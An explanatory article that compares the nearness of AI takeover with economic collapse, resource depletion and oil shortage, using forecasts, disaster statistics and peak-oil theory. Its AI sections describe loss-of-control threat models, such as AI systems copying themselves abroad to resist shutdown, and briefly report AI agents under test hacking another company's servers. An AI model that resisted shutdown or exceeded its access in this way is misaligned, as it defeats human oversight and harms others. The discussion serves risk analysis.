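# Is an AI Takeover a Nearer Danger than Economic Collapse, Resource Scarcity or Energy Shortage?

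## What the dangers are and what "nearer" means

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's wishes. It is popularly called a "robot takeover", but it doesn't require robots. Software with access to networks, money and people might be enough. The concern goes back to founders of computing such as Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, and recent gains in AI capabilities have revived it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international panel of experts. It now competes for attention with older worries that the economy will collapse, that oil, water or metals will run out, or that a war will cut off the energy supply.

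Whether an AI takeover is nearer than the other dangers depends on how bad an event has to be to count and on what "nearer" means. People seldom state either choice. "Nearer" has at least three senses, and they can give different answers.

### The four dangers

Researchers who study AI takeover mostly use the term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For example, a government might order its engineers to switch off the system running the national payment network, but copies keep running on servers abroad, control the accounts that pay for those servers, and survive every attempt to remove them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), distinguishes this from an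 ordinary malfunction. A faulty system may do a lot of harm, but it does not try to keep its power when people intervene. Systems that seek power would resist, and humans "could end up permanently disempowered". Control could also be lost more slowly. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people passively cede control. If a takeover has to go against people's wishes, these cases become takeovers only when people want to make their own decisions again and cannot.

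Economic collapse is a fall in output so deep and long that money, trade and public services stop working normally. Shopkeepers refuse the currency, importers cannot pay for medicine, and teachers and police officers go months without a wage that buys anything. People often call much milder downturns a collapse.

Depletion is the gradual using up of a resource, so that the supply shrinks or becomes much more expensive. Farmers who pump groundwater faster than rain replaces it have to drill deeper every decade and pay more for pumping, until the poorest give up, but there is no specific day on which the water runs out.

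A supply interruption is a sudden loss of supply through war, accident or policy while the resource remains. In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States, and American drivers queued for petrol. The oil was still in the ground, and shipments resumed the next year. Drivers cannot tell an interruption from depletion by the price at the pump, which is one reason people confuse the two, but an interruption can end with a ceasefire or an agreement.

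### A ladder of severity

Each of these dangers can vary in severity. Four thresholds, two from economics and two from the study of human extinction, form a rough scale.

| Rung | Threshold | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Recession | A significant fall in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months | One country |
| Economic disaster | A fall of at least 10% in output or consumption per person | One country |
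| Global catastrophe | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | The world |
| Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people remain alive | The world |

Recession, the mildest level of economic decline, has the loosest definition. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) committee that dates American recessions weighs depth, spread and duration, and lets an extreme reading on one make up for a weak reading on another. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* gives the example of 2020, when activity fell only from February to April. The committee still called it a recession because the drop was so large and widespread.

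The 10% line for a disaster comes from economists' work on rare, deep slumps. In *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, Barro and Ursúa (2008) measured each fall from peak to trough, however many years it took. The falls that passed the line averaged 21–22% and lasted about three and a half years. According to NBER's summary of the paper, also titled *Macroeconomic Crises Since 1870* (2008), output per person fell by 29% in the United States between 1929 and 1933, and by 41% in France during the Second World War. Both were economic disasters, but it is less clear whether they were collapses, because the threshold measures output, not whether the currency and the courts still work. Americans had lost thousands of banks by 1933, but they still paid in dollars. Economic collapse therefore begins somewhere above the second rung, and there is no standard figure for how far above.

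The two upper thresholds come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest whose results were later published in a peer-reviewed paper, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Rose Hadshar gives the exact wording in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the contest. A global catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million of the roughly eight billion people alive. The tenth is a convention, and other writers draw the line elsewhere. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the scholarship, offers no single precise definition of global catastrophic risk because the field has none. Wherever the line is drawn, a global catastrophe is far worse than the second rung, since a country can lose a quarter of its output and hardly any of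 its people.

AI takeover fits this ladder badly because the upper rungs are defined by deaths, while a takeover is about who is in control. If people lived on, well fed and unharmed, under systems they could not remove, neither of the tournament's thresholds would be met. Philosophers use a wider category, existential risk, which Nick Bostrom defines as a risk that could end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or permanently ruin most of its chances of a desirable future. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, therefore rejects the simple view that existential catastrophe is the same thing as human extinction.

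The AI danger has low rungs as well, which popular discussion tends to skip. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, sorted scenarios from the literature by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They ended up with three degrees of loss of control:

- "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. It stays under the level of economic damage at which American agencies treat an event as national, which puts it below even a recession.
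- "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as when humanity dies out.

They left human disempowerment out of their scope because it is so uncertain, so the well-fed takeover has no place in their scheme either.

These levels of severity matter because popular comparisons often set the worst form of one danger against a milder form of another. Someone who asks whether to fear AI more than "the economy" may well be comparing human extinction with a slump like that of the 1930s. The economy then comes out as the more frequent danger and AI as the graver one, but both results follow from the choice of severity levels rather than from evidence about either danger. A mismatch can also make AI look trivial, as when a chatbot that falsely promises a customer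 a refund is compared with the end of industrial civilisation for lack of oil.

A fair comparison considers harms of the same severity. One can ask whether AI systems or a banking crisis will sooner cost a country a tenth of its output, or whether AI systems or a breakdown in energy supply will sooner kill a tenth of humanity. At the highest level of severity there is little to compare, since it is hard to describe how a banking crisis or an exhausted oil field could leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar's list of extinction risks from the tournament includes AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and causes outside human activity, but has no separate entry for economic collapse or resource depletion.

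### Three meanings of "nearer"

A danger can be nearer in the sense that people expect it to happen first, and much of the disagreement over AI is about dates. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview in which Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a follow-up project with 22 participants. The sceptics among them put the risk from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the worried participants put it at 25%. Over the next thousand years, and for a broader set of bad outcomes, the two groups gave 30% and 40%. These estimates must be closer partly because the broader set also included a halving of the population together with a large drop in wellbeing. Still, a sceptic who answers 30% sees a substantial risk from AI, but mostly after 2100.

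Sudden events are easier to date than gradual ones. Resource depletion and a slow surrender of decisions to machines don't happen on a single day, so anyone ranking them by nearness must first decide what threshold counts as each having happened.

In its second sense, "nearer" means more likely to happen in any given year. This is the natural measure for dangers that recur. The next recession will probably come before an AI takeover, but that is not very informative, because recessions happen so often that the next one will probably come before almost any other danger.

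The third sense is the time left to act, which depends on both when the event would happen and how long preparation takes. If a region will run short of water in thirty years and needs twenty-five to build reservoirs and pipelines, it has five years to decide. An oil embargo might come next year, but a country that has filled its storage tanks has already done much of its preparation. In this sense the water shortage is the nearer danger, even though it would come much later.

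It also matters whether people can repair the damage afterwards. NBER's committee waits months before it announces that a recession has begun, and the delay is tolerable because most recessions are brief. Loss of control, in the severe form, is by definition something that people cannot undo or can undo only at extreme cost, so the useful work has to come before it. That is how the *International AI Safety Report 2026* can hold two views that look contradictory: that AI systems lacked the abilities a loss of control would require, and that managing the risk could still take substantial advance preparation. (The assessment of abilities dates from February 2026, some months before AI agents under test at OpenAI hacked into another company's servers.)

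### Turning a long-range probability into an annual one

Forecasts about AI usually give a single probability for the whole period up to some distant year, while research on economic disasters gives a probability per year. Comparing the two requires converting them to the same time period.

Let P be the probability that an event happens at least once within T years, and h the probability that it happens in any one year. Assume that h stays the same throughout and that one year's luck does not affect the next. The chance of getting through a single year without the event is 1 − h, so the chance of getting through all T years is (1 − h)^T. That must equal 1 − P, and solving for h gives

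h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

In the other direction, P = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10% over 75 years, roughly the rest of the century. The seventy-fifth root of 0.9 is about 0.9986, so the yearly chance, h, is about 0.14%, or one in 700.

Barro and Ursúa estimate that a given country has about a 3.5% chance of an economic disaster each year. The probability of ten years without one is 0.965^10, or about 70%, which leaves a 30% chance of at least one disaster in a decade. Multiplying 3.5% by ten gives 35%, which is close enough, but multiplying it by thirty gives an impossible 105% for thirty years. Over the 75 years used in the AI example, the chance of at least one disaster is 93%.

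So the economic danger is about 25 times as probable in a given year. But the economic figure is for one country losing a tenth of its output, while the AI figure is for the whole world losing control of its affairs. Because these events differ so much in severity and geographic scope, the ratio shows little beyond which is more frequent.

If both annual chances were constant and independent of each other, the danger that is more probable in a given year would also be the one to expect first. At 3.5% and 0.14% a year, the economic disaster would come before the takeover about 96% of the time. But if the chances change over time, the more probable danger this year may not be the one to expect first. Suppose one danger has a 1% chance every year, and another is impossible for ten years and then has a 10% chance every year. The first is more probable today, but the second will happen first about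 four times in five.

AI looks more like the danger that starts at zero. No system that existed in 1990 could have taken over anything, so the annual chance then was nil. The chance now depends on what current systems can do, whether they tend to use those abilities against people, and how much access people give them. All three change over time. In the February 2026 assessment, the length of task that AI agents could handle on their own had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. A constant rate spreads the risk evenly over the century and so hides when the risk is concentrated. If all of that illustrative 10% fell within a single decade, the annual chance would be about 1% during that decade and zero in all other years, so the average of 0.14% would be wrong for every year.

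The tournament's forecasters also expected the yearly risk to change over time. Among its superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-range questions, the median chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe was 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. That is roughly 0.001% a year up to 2030, 0.036% a year for the next two decades and 0.028% a year after that. Medians for separate dates may not match any one person's forecasts, but this can't explain a nearly thirtyfold jump after 2030. Spreading the 2100 figure evenly across the years would give a risk by 2030 more than twenty times as high as the superforecasters' median.

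Economic disasters also come at an uneven rate, because wars and depressions bunch them together. Barro and Ursúa nevertheless assume in their model that shocks are independent and their odds constant, but they can average over well over a century of crises in dozens of countries. AI takeover has no such record, so estimates of how the risk changes over time rest on judgement, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events.

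## How an economic collapse happens and how often

Economies shrink often and collapse rarely, because a collapse takes several failures in a row and governments have ways of stopping most of them.

### From a shock to a collapse

An economic collapse usually starts when the price falls for something that people bought with borrowed money, such as shares, houses or land. Owners feel poorer and spend less. Those who borrowed against the asset may have to sell it to repay their lenders, which pushes the price down further. Often this doesn't lead to a depression. The Harvard economist Robert Barro counted 195 stock-market crashes and 84 depressions in 25 countries up to 2006, in a study whose abstract The American Prospect reprinted. He defined a crash as a loss of at least 25% after inflation, and a depression as a fall of at least 10% in the wider economy. Only 58 of the crashes, about three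 in ten, came with a depression. When American share prices roughly halved between 2000 and 2002, for example, the recession was mild. However, about seven in ten depressions came with a crash.

A crash becomes more dangerous when it reaches the banks. A bank lends for years but promises depositors their money on demand. Suppose it has lent $100 million, of which $92 million came from depositors and $8 million from its owners. If 8% of the loans are never repaid, the owners' money is gone and any further loss falls on the depositors. Whoever withdraws first gets paid in full, so it makes sense to withdraw even from a bank that is probably sound. If many depositors do, the bank has to sell loans cheaply to pay them, and can end up with the losses they feared.

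Two arrangements usually stop a run. The central bank acts as lender of last resort, lending against good collateral to solvent banks that are short of cash. Deposit insurance removes depositors' reason to rush to withdraw their money. The United States introduced federal deposit insurance only after the bank failures of the early 1930s. Neither arrangement helps much if the banks are insolvent and too big for the state to rescue. Iceland's three largest banks failed in 2008 after growing to several times the size of the national economy. Ireland guaranteed its banks that year, and by 2010 the government itself needed a rescue loan.

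Even so, a typical banking crisis does not amount to an economic disaster. According to a literature survey summarised by Macro Hive, a research firm, about a quarter of some 200 peacetime recessions between 1870 and 2015 were financial crises. Six years after such a crisis, output per person was 5–6% lower on average, compared with 4% for a normal cycle. These figures are second-hand and rough, but they are well below the 10% line.

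Banks cut lending next. A furniture maker pays for timber and wages weeks before a shop pays for the tables, and covers the gap with a bank loan. If the bank refuses to renew the loan, the firm can close even with plenty of orders. Existing debts also become harder to repay if prices and wages fall. American prices fell by about 25% between 1929 and 1933, and if wages fall by the same amount, a fixed debt takes a third more hours of work to repay. Central banks respond by cutting interest rates and buying bonds, governments put new capital into banks, and courts or creditors write down debts that borrowers cannot repay in full.

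If that fails, firms lay people off, the unemployed buy less, and more firms lose their customers. About a quarter of American workers had no job in 1933. Tax revenue drops just as more people need help, and a government that cuts its spending to balance the budget makes the slump worse. Unemployment benefit and public spending can break this loop, but only while the government can borrow. Governments' ability to borrow is less secure than it was. Business Standard (2026) reported that in October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and lends to governments in difficulty, warned that high public debt raises the risk of sharply higher borrowing costs.

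A government that can't borrow has to cut spending, default or get its central bank to create the money. Creating money works for a while if the debts are in the country's own currency. If they are in dollars, they cost more to repay as the local currency falls. Once people expect prices to keep rising, they spend their wages the same day, and taxes lose most of their value before the state collects them. At this point a deep slump becomes a collapse. Countries have recovered through a deal with creditors, a foreign loan or a new currency. Germany introduced a new currency in November 1923 and ended its hyperinflation within weeks.

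A war can skip most of these steps. Bombing, blockade and conscription cut output directly, whatever state the banks are in.

### How often economies have lost a tenth of their output

The best evidence on how often economies collapse comes from research on why shares have returned so much more than safe government bills. The researchers' explanation is that investors want compensation for the small chance of a ruinous slump, so they had to estimate that chance.

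Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, looked for falls of at least 15% in output per person over a hundred years in 35 countries: twenty richer ones, eight in Latin America and seven in Asia. He found 60, which implies a 1.7% chance per year for any one country. The average fall was 29%.

Barro and Ursúa then lowered the threshold to 10%, started in 1870, and added consumer spending, which shows what people have to live on better than output does. They found 152 output crises in 36 countries and 95 consumption crises in 24. A rough calculation for output matches their rate of 3.5% a year. Thirty-six countries over 137 years make about 4,900 country-years, and 152 crises of three and a half years each take up about 530 of them. Dividing the 152 crises by the remaining 4,400 or so normal years gives about 3.5%. The lower threshold explains part of the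 gap between the two rates, since counting the other 21 falls of 10–14% in Barro's own sample would have raised his rate to 2.3%.

The causes matter as much as the total. Sorting Barro's 60 falls by episode gives this:

| Episode | Falls of 15% or more | Deepest fall |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | 13 | 35% (Austria, Finland) |
| Great Depression | 16 | 36% (Uruguay) |
| Spanish Civil War | 2 | 31% (Spain) |
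| Second World War | 18 | 64% (Germany, Greece) |
| Later depressions | 11 | 30% (Peru) |

The two world wars account for more than half of the falls, including the worst. Ten countries lost 45% or more of their output per person, all in the Second World War. Without the three wars in the table, 27 falls remain, which puts a given country's chance of a fall at about 0.8% a year. Its chance of at least one in 75 years then drops from a little over 70% to about 44%. Barro and Ursúa's explanation of share returns held up under several changes to the model, but not when they left out the war crises.

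Which rate to use depends on the question. For a family whose country loses a third of its output, the loss is an economic disaster whether a banking crisis or a war caused it. But the rate of 3.5% a year includes many disasters caused by war, so using it to compare the economy with AI as separate dangers counts those wars as part of the economic danger.

The odds have also changed over time. None of the eleven later depressions in Barro's table struck any of the twenty richer countries, and nine of them struck just five Latin American ones. Barro and Ursúa also found that consumption growth varied less from year to year after 1947, especially in the richer countries. Its standard deviation there was 4.2 percentage points before 1914, 8.7 between 1914 and 1947, and 2.6 from 1948 to 2006. In the poorer countries it fell only from 8.9 to 5.4 between the last two periods. A single rate of 3.5%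 is therefore probably too high for a rich country at peace. Whether it is too high for a rich country in general depends on the chance of another world war, which can't be determined from economic data. Barro also suggests counting global shocks. The century had three, so the whole world entered one at a rate of 3% a year, but three cases are little evidence for estimating a rate.

Gaps in the data, by contrast, make collapses look rarer than they were, because countries tend to stop keeping accounts in the worst years. Malaysia and Singapore have no figures for most of the 1940s, and Barro and Ursúa left out both countries because including only their good years would have understated how often disasters happen. They also left out Russia, Egypt and Ireland, for which they had not yet assembled good enough series. The historical data they inherited from the economist Angus Maddison had a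 smooth line for Mexico from 1910 to 1919, despite a revolution and a civil war. Revisions can be large even for well-documented countries. Barro's table shows France losing 49% of its output per person in the Second World War, but the later figure is 41%.

Output figures can also understate hardship. Barro and Ursúa found that French consumer spending per person fell by 58% between 1938 and 1945, much more than output did. In Britain, output rose during both world wars while consumer spending dropped sharply, because the extra production was mostly military. Per-person averages also don't show which people went hungry.

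### The Great Depression and the end of the Soviet economy

The Great Depression is the clearest case of the financial sequence running almost to completion. American output per person fell by 31% between 1929 and 1933 in Barro's data, a little more than in the later study. Canada and Chile lost 33%. Britain, which traded with all of them, lost about 7%. The initial shock alone can't explain that range, and policy and banking probably account for much of it. Britain left the gold standard in 1931, which let it cut interest rates, and no major British bank failed. The United States stayed on gold until 1933 and lost thousands of banks. Even so, Barro notes, the Depression did not lead to default on assets such as government bills, although the US government did cancel clauses promising bondholders payment in gold.

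American death rates fell during the worst years, except for suicide. This fits what economists have seen in many milder recessions, when traffic and workplace accidents decline. It shows that even a slump this deep need not cause a wave of deaths as long as food, water and basic medicine keep reaching people, though it doesn't show that poverty is harmless.

Output per person in the United States passed its 1929 peak around 1939 and later returned to the level implied by its pre-1914 growth trend. Barro and Ursúa call the country almost unique in this. Elsewhere, most of the loss was permanent, and growth resumed from a lower level. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2010) measures this pattern with a statistical model of 24 countries, in which a disaster can unfold over several years and do both temporary and permanent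 damage. It estimates that in the average disaster, consumption falls by about 30% over six years and then recovers roughly half of the loss. This makes a typical disaster longer and deeper than Barro and Ursúa's simpler count suggests.

The former Soviet bloc fared worse. In a footnote, Barro mentions 25 falls of 15% or more in formerly Communist countries during the 1990s. That is almost half as many as the 60 disasters he found in 35 countries over a century, but neither the 60 nor the headline frequencies include them.

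In Russia, for example, output shrank by roughly 40% between 1990 and 1998. Prices rose about 26-fold in 1992 alone, which wiped out most people's savings. Employers paid wages months late or in goods, and much of industry traded by barter, so money and public services had stopped working normally. The measured fall in output is partly an illusion, because Soviet factories had made many things that nobody wanted and statisticians missed much of the new private trade. But more people did die, and life expectancy for Russian men dropped from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994, a very unusual fall for an industrial country not fighting a major war. Researchers disagree about how much of this to blame on the economy. Alcohol was the largest immediate cause, and an anti-drinking campaign in the 1980s had only postponed some of the deaths.

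The countries of the Soviet bloc shared one shock, but their recoveries took anywhere from a few years to more than thirty. Russian output regained its 1990 level in about 2007. Poland, which also began the 1990s with very high inflation and a large foreign debt, had recovered its losses by the middle of the decade. Ukraine had still not regained its 1990 output when Russia invaded in 2022.

### Whether a debt crisis can end a civilisation

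A common argument is that a debt crisis can't end a civilisation, because debt is a promise between people, which a parliament can cancel, and not a physical limit like an empty aquifer. When a government defaults, its creditors lose money, but the country still has its farms, power stations and engineers.

Much of the record supports this. Argentina's output per person fell by 21% between 1998 and 2002 and the government defaulted on its debts, yet total output had passed its old peak by 2005. The deepest peacetime fall in Barro's table is 36%, in Uruguay, which survived as a country.

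The argument is flawed because production also depends on promises to deliver goods and pay for them. Russia had much the same mines, fields and engineers in 1992 as in 1990, but it had lost the orders, payments and contracts that let steelworks managers know whom to supply and count on being paid. Output fell as if the country had lost a good part of its equipment. Imports also depend on credit. When Sri Lanka ran out of foreign currency in 2022, drivers queued for days for petrol that was plentiful abroad.

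Debt crises can also do harm through politics. German output per person fell by 18% between 1928 and 1932, far less than in the United States, but the slump helped to bring the Nazis to power, though historians dispute how much. The war that followed cut German output per person by 64% and killed tens of millions of people worldwide. War seems the most likely way that a debt crisis could do lasting damage to a civilisation.

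So the argument is right that economic collapse need not be permanent, but it understates the harm. A society can rewrite its debts, and none of the collapses described here destroyed one permanently, but a country can lose years of life expectancy while it renegotiates. The evidence is also limited because countries that collapsed in the past could usually borrow, trade or get food from others that had not. If every country collapsed at once, there would be no outside lender. In the nearest precedent, the early 1930s, Britain avoided the worst, and the crisis hardly affected the Soviet Union's closed economy through finance.

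### The position in October 2026

The world economy is nowhere near collapse. The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook: Resilience Under Strain, Urgent Choices* (2026) forecasts world growth of 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, as ABC News's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports. The IMF expects growth of 3.4% in 2027. Heavy investment in AI has offset much of the damage from a war in the Middle East that has made oil far more expensive. But growth is concentrated in fewer countries, with 32 now accounting for 95% of it, compared with 54 in April, and the IMF calls the medium-term outlook "lackluster", according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026).

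An economy that relies on one kind of investment is vulnerable if that investment stops. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6% of its annual output. According to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese account of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, that is a larger share than railways, the electricity grid or the internet took in their day.

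The IMF has estimated what a slump in AI investment might do, in a scenario that follows the first steps of the sequence described above. AI raises productivity less than hoped, and firms stop building data centres. This alone lowers American output by 0.8% and, through Asian exporters of chips and other hardware, world output by up to 0.4%. Then share prices fall, credit tightens, households spend less and bond yields rise. With these effects included, world output is 1.1% lower by 2028 and American output 1.8% lower, so well over half of the global loss comes from the financial reaction. Jason Wu, an assistant director at the IMF, singled out the debts involved, which "may be difficult to service" if AI earns less than its backers expect, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026).

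Petya Koeva Brooks, the IMF's deputy research director, said that even this was unlikely to bring growth down to the level of a global recession. The world economy can be in recession while still growing. It normally grows by 3% or more, and in April the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) described growth of around 2% as close to a recession. 凤凰网 reports that the slump could take up to 1.3 percentage points off growth in 2028. If growth that year would otherwise have matched the 3.4% forecast for 2027, the slump could cut it to about 2.1%, which may leave little margin above a recession.

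The IMF presented this as a scenario rather than a forecast and did not say how likely it was. The 1.1% loss is about a ninth of the 10% threshold for an economic disaster. It is also measured against where output would otherwise have been, so the world economy would still be larger in 2028 than it is now. An AI slump would become an economic disaster only if the later safeguards also failed, starting with the banks. Moody's chief credit officer noted that the largest technology companies had entered the boom with plenty of cash, which gives them some protection. Smaller firms have less. In the week of the IMF's October meetings, bonds of data-centre companies such as CoreWeave fell and two Australian operators postponed selling shares to the public.

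The IMF also lists a trigger involving AI: advanced programs that slipped out of control, or that someone used for a devastating cyberattack, could destroy investors' confidence in the technology, 凤凰网 reports. A limited loss of control might therefore do more harm through the stock market than the software did directly.

War is probably already pushing three countries past the disaster threshold, a 10% fall in output per person. The IMF expects total output in 2026 to shrink by 16% in Iraq, 16.7% in Kuwait and 15.6% in Qatar, according to Business Standard. Iran's forecast fall of 7.6% is too small to cross the threshold, at least within one year. The fall per person also depends on population. If Iraq's population grows by 2%, its output per person falls by nearly 18%. Kuwait and Qatar rely on foreign workers, many of whom may leave in a war, which would make the fall per person smaller.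 But Qatar would have to lose about 6% of its residents, and Kuwait more than 7%, to bring that fall below 10%.

Three new disasters in a year would not be unusual by historical standards. At a rate of 3.5% a year, six or seven of the IMF's 191 members would enter a disaster annually, though that rate comes from 36 countries and may not apply to the rest. A disaster also does not have to become a collapse. Kuwait and Qatar can pay salaries from their large foreign investments for years, while Iraq has much less to draw on. The IMF expects the economies of the Middle East and Central Asia to grow by 6.3% in 2027, assuming oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz resume by March.

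## Peak oil: the argument and its record

Peak oil is the date after which world oil production falls because the resource itself is running down, rather than because a war has cut off supplies. People who worry about it fear that an economy built around a growing supply can't cope with a shrinking one. They don't usually expect the oil to run out soon after the peak, since about half would still be in the ground.

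### Hubbert's curve

The theory comes from M. King Hubbert, an American geophysicist who worked for Shell. Output from an oil region starts and ends at zero, and its total can't exceed the region's recoverable oil. At first, each discovery pays for more drilling and shows geologists where to look next, so output grows almost exponentially. The biggest fields tend to turn up early because they are the easiest to find. Later fields are smaller, and eventually they can't make up for the decline of the old ones. Hubbert drew his first curves by hand and later used the logistic function, the S-shaped curve that biologists use for a population filling its habitat.

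Let U be the total amount of recoverable oil, Q the amount produced up to year t, m the year of the peak, and k the growth rate at the start. Then

Q = U / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Yearly output, P, is the slope of that curve:

P = kQ(1 − Q/U)

While Q is small, the bracket is close to 1 and output grows at about the rate k. As Q approaches U, the bracket shrinks towards zero. Output peaks when Q is half of U, and the decline mirrors the rise, which gives a bell curve.

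An analyst can also use the second equation to estimate U. Dividing both sides by Q gives P/Q = k(1 − Q/U), which is a straight line when plotted against Q. The analyst plots past production this way and extends the line until P/Q reaches zero, where Q equals U. The peak is then ln(U/Q − 1)/k years away, where Q is production to date.

By the end of 1997, for example, the world had produced about 800 billion barrels of oil and was producing about 24 billion a year. If the recoverable total was 1,800 billion barrels, k is 5.4% and the peak was 4.1 years away, in early 2002. If the total was half as large again, at 2,700 billion barrels, the same production figures give a k of 4.3% and a peak in early 2018.

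An extra 900 billion barrels of oil delay the peak by only 16 years, although they would last more than 37 years at the 1997 rate of use. Half of the extra oil comes out after the peak, and the rest is used faster because output rises higher before it starts to fall. This is why people who expected an early peak were seldom impressed by news of large discoveries.

But the equation has no term for price or technology. It treats U as fixed by geology, when the amount of oil people can recover depends on what buyers will pay and what drillers know how to do. If U keeps growing, the peak keeps moving later.

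### The forecasts and what happened

In 1956 Hubbert told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute that US oil output would peak in about 1965 if recoverable oil totalled 150 billion barrels, and in about 1970 if it totalled 200 billion. Output peaked in 1970, about 17% above his curve, but for the next quarter of a century it declined much as he had expected. He had made the forecast while the industry was still growing, and the forecast's success made his reputation.

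His forecast for the world, in the same paper, was much less accurate. He expected oil output to peak in about 2000 at 12.5 billion barrels a year. Actual output that year was about twice as high and still rising.

The American decline ended too. Output fell to a low of about 5 million barrels a day in 2008, passed the 1970 record in 2018 and exceeded 13 million in 2024. Most of the increase came from shale. Companies drill down to a layer of dense rock, then sideways through it, and crack the rock with high-pressure water and sand so that the oil can flow out. Geologists had long known the oil was there, but few companies could extract it profitably until methods improved and oil prices rose. Even without Alaska, the country has now produced well over 200 billion barrels, more than Hubbert's higher estimate of what it would ever produce.

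The best-known forecast for the world appeared in *Scientific American* in 1998. Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, two geologists with long careers in the oil industry, estimated that about 1,000 billion barrels of conventional oil remained to be produced, and that output would start to fall before 2010. Conventional oil flows from ordinary wells, so their estimate left out shale oil, tar sands and very heavy oil. They distrusted official reserve figures, and had some reason to. In the late 1980s several members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) sharply raised their reported reserves, when a larger figure could support a larger export quota.

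World oil production did not fall before 2010, and by 2018 it was about a quarter higher than in 1998. The world has pumped more than 700 billion barrels since the article came out, yet the reserves that countries and companies report have grown from about 1,000 billion barrels to about 1,700 billion. More than a quarter of today's figure is Canadian tar sands and Venezuelan heavy oil, which Campbell and Laherrère deliberately left out, and outsiders cannot check some of the rest.

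The 1998 forecast was roughly right about when output of conventional crude would stop growing. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries founded after the 1973 embargo, has since put the peak in the second half of the 2000s. Cheap oil also became scarce for a while, as forecast, and the price rose above $140 a barrel in 2008. But shale drillers and others then supplied more than enough oil to make up the shortfall. Petrol can be made from these other sources too, so total oil output is the relevant measure for the question of collapse.

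Hubbert's halfway rule still gives a peak within a few years. The world has produced nearly 1,600 billion barrels and has reported reserves of 1,700 billion, a total of about 3,300 billion, and it will have used half of that before 2030. The same calculation in 1998 gave a peak in about 2002. Companies have little reason to spend money proving oil that they won't sell for forty years, so reported reserves tend to cover only a few decades of use. Adding them to past output will therefore often put a mature industry close to halfway. The rule may be right one day, but it is little help in predicting when production will peak.

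### Why a peak might bring collapse

Whether a peak in oil output would lead to collapse depends on how fast output fell afterwards and how quickly people could manage without the lost oil.

Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, made the most careful version of the argument in about 2012. In *The Way is Shut*, an essay on his blog Do the Math, he reviewed the alternatives to fossil fuels and found that most of them produce electricity, which met only about a third of energy demand. Cars, lorries, ships and aircraft ran on liquid fuel. He expected world oil output to start falling "within the decade" and then drop by several per cent a year, faster than the transport fleet could change. A 2005 report for the US Department of Energy by Robert Hirsch and two colleagues had similarly warned that even a crash programme begun at the peak would leave the world short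 of liquid fuel for more than twenty years, so governments would have to start two decades before the peak.

Economists answer that a shortage raises the price of oil, which makes people use less, makes more expensive oil worth extracting, and helps substitutes compete. This happened after the price rises of the 1970s. World oil consumption fell by about a tenth between 1979 and 1983, partly because of recession but also because power companies switched to coal, gas and nuclear energy and drivers bought smaller cars. The world now uses less than half as much oil per unit of economic output as it did in 1973.

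Substitution has also reached transport, where Murphy thought it would be hardest. Electric cars made up 25% of new cars sold worldwide in 2025, up from 5% in 2020, according to the energy columnist Bousso in *IEA's bullish oil outlook is a nod to Trump* (2025). Road transport accounts for about 45% of oil use. An electric car needs about a third as much energy per kilometre as a petrol car, because most of the energy in petrol is lost as heat. Replacing oil therefore doesn't require an equal amount of energy from other sources.

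Replacing oil is still slow. Cars last fifteen years or more, so most of those on the road in 2030 will still burn oil even if sales of electric cars keep growing. Oil is harder to replace in aircraft and plastics. Prices also ration fuel according to who can pay. If oil output fell by 4% a year, a rich commuter might buy an electric car while a farmer in Malawi gave up a diesel pump. The adjustment would look smooth on average, but the poorest people could lose food and income.

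The oil shortage of 2026 is only a rough test of the argument, because war caused it rather than geology. The IEA expects world oil demand to fall by 2.7 million barrels a day, or about 2.6%, according to WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026). The IMF still expects the world economy to grow by 3.1%, so a fall of that size in one year need not shrink it. But importers could draw on stocks and expect the oil to return, whereas after a true peak the shortage would worsen each year.

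#### The rising energy cost of energy

Drilling, pumping and refining oil all use energy. Researchers measure this with the energy return on investment, which is the energy a source delivers divided by the energy used to get it. If the return is R, the share of the delivered energy left for other uses is 1 − 1/R. That share is 95% at a return of 20, 90% at 10 and 80% at 5. Below that it drops steeply, to 50% at a return of 2 and nothing at 1.

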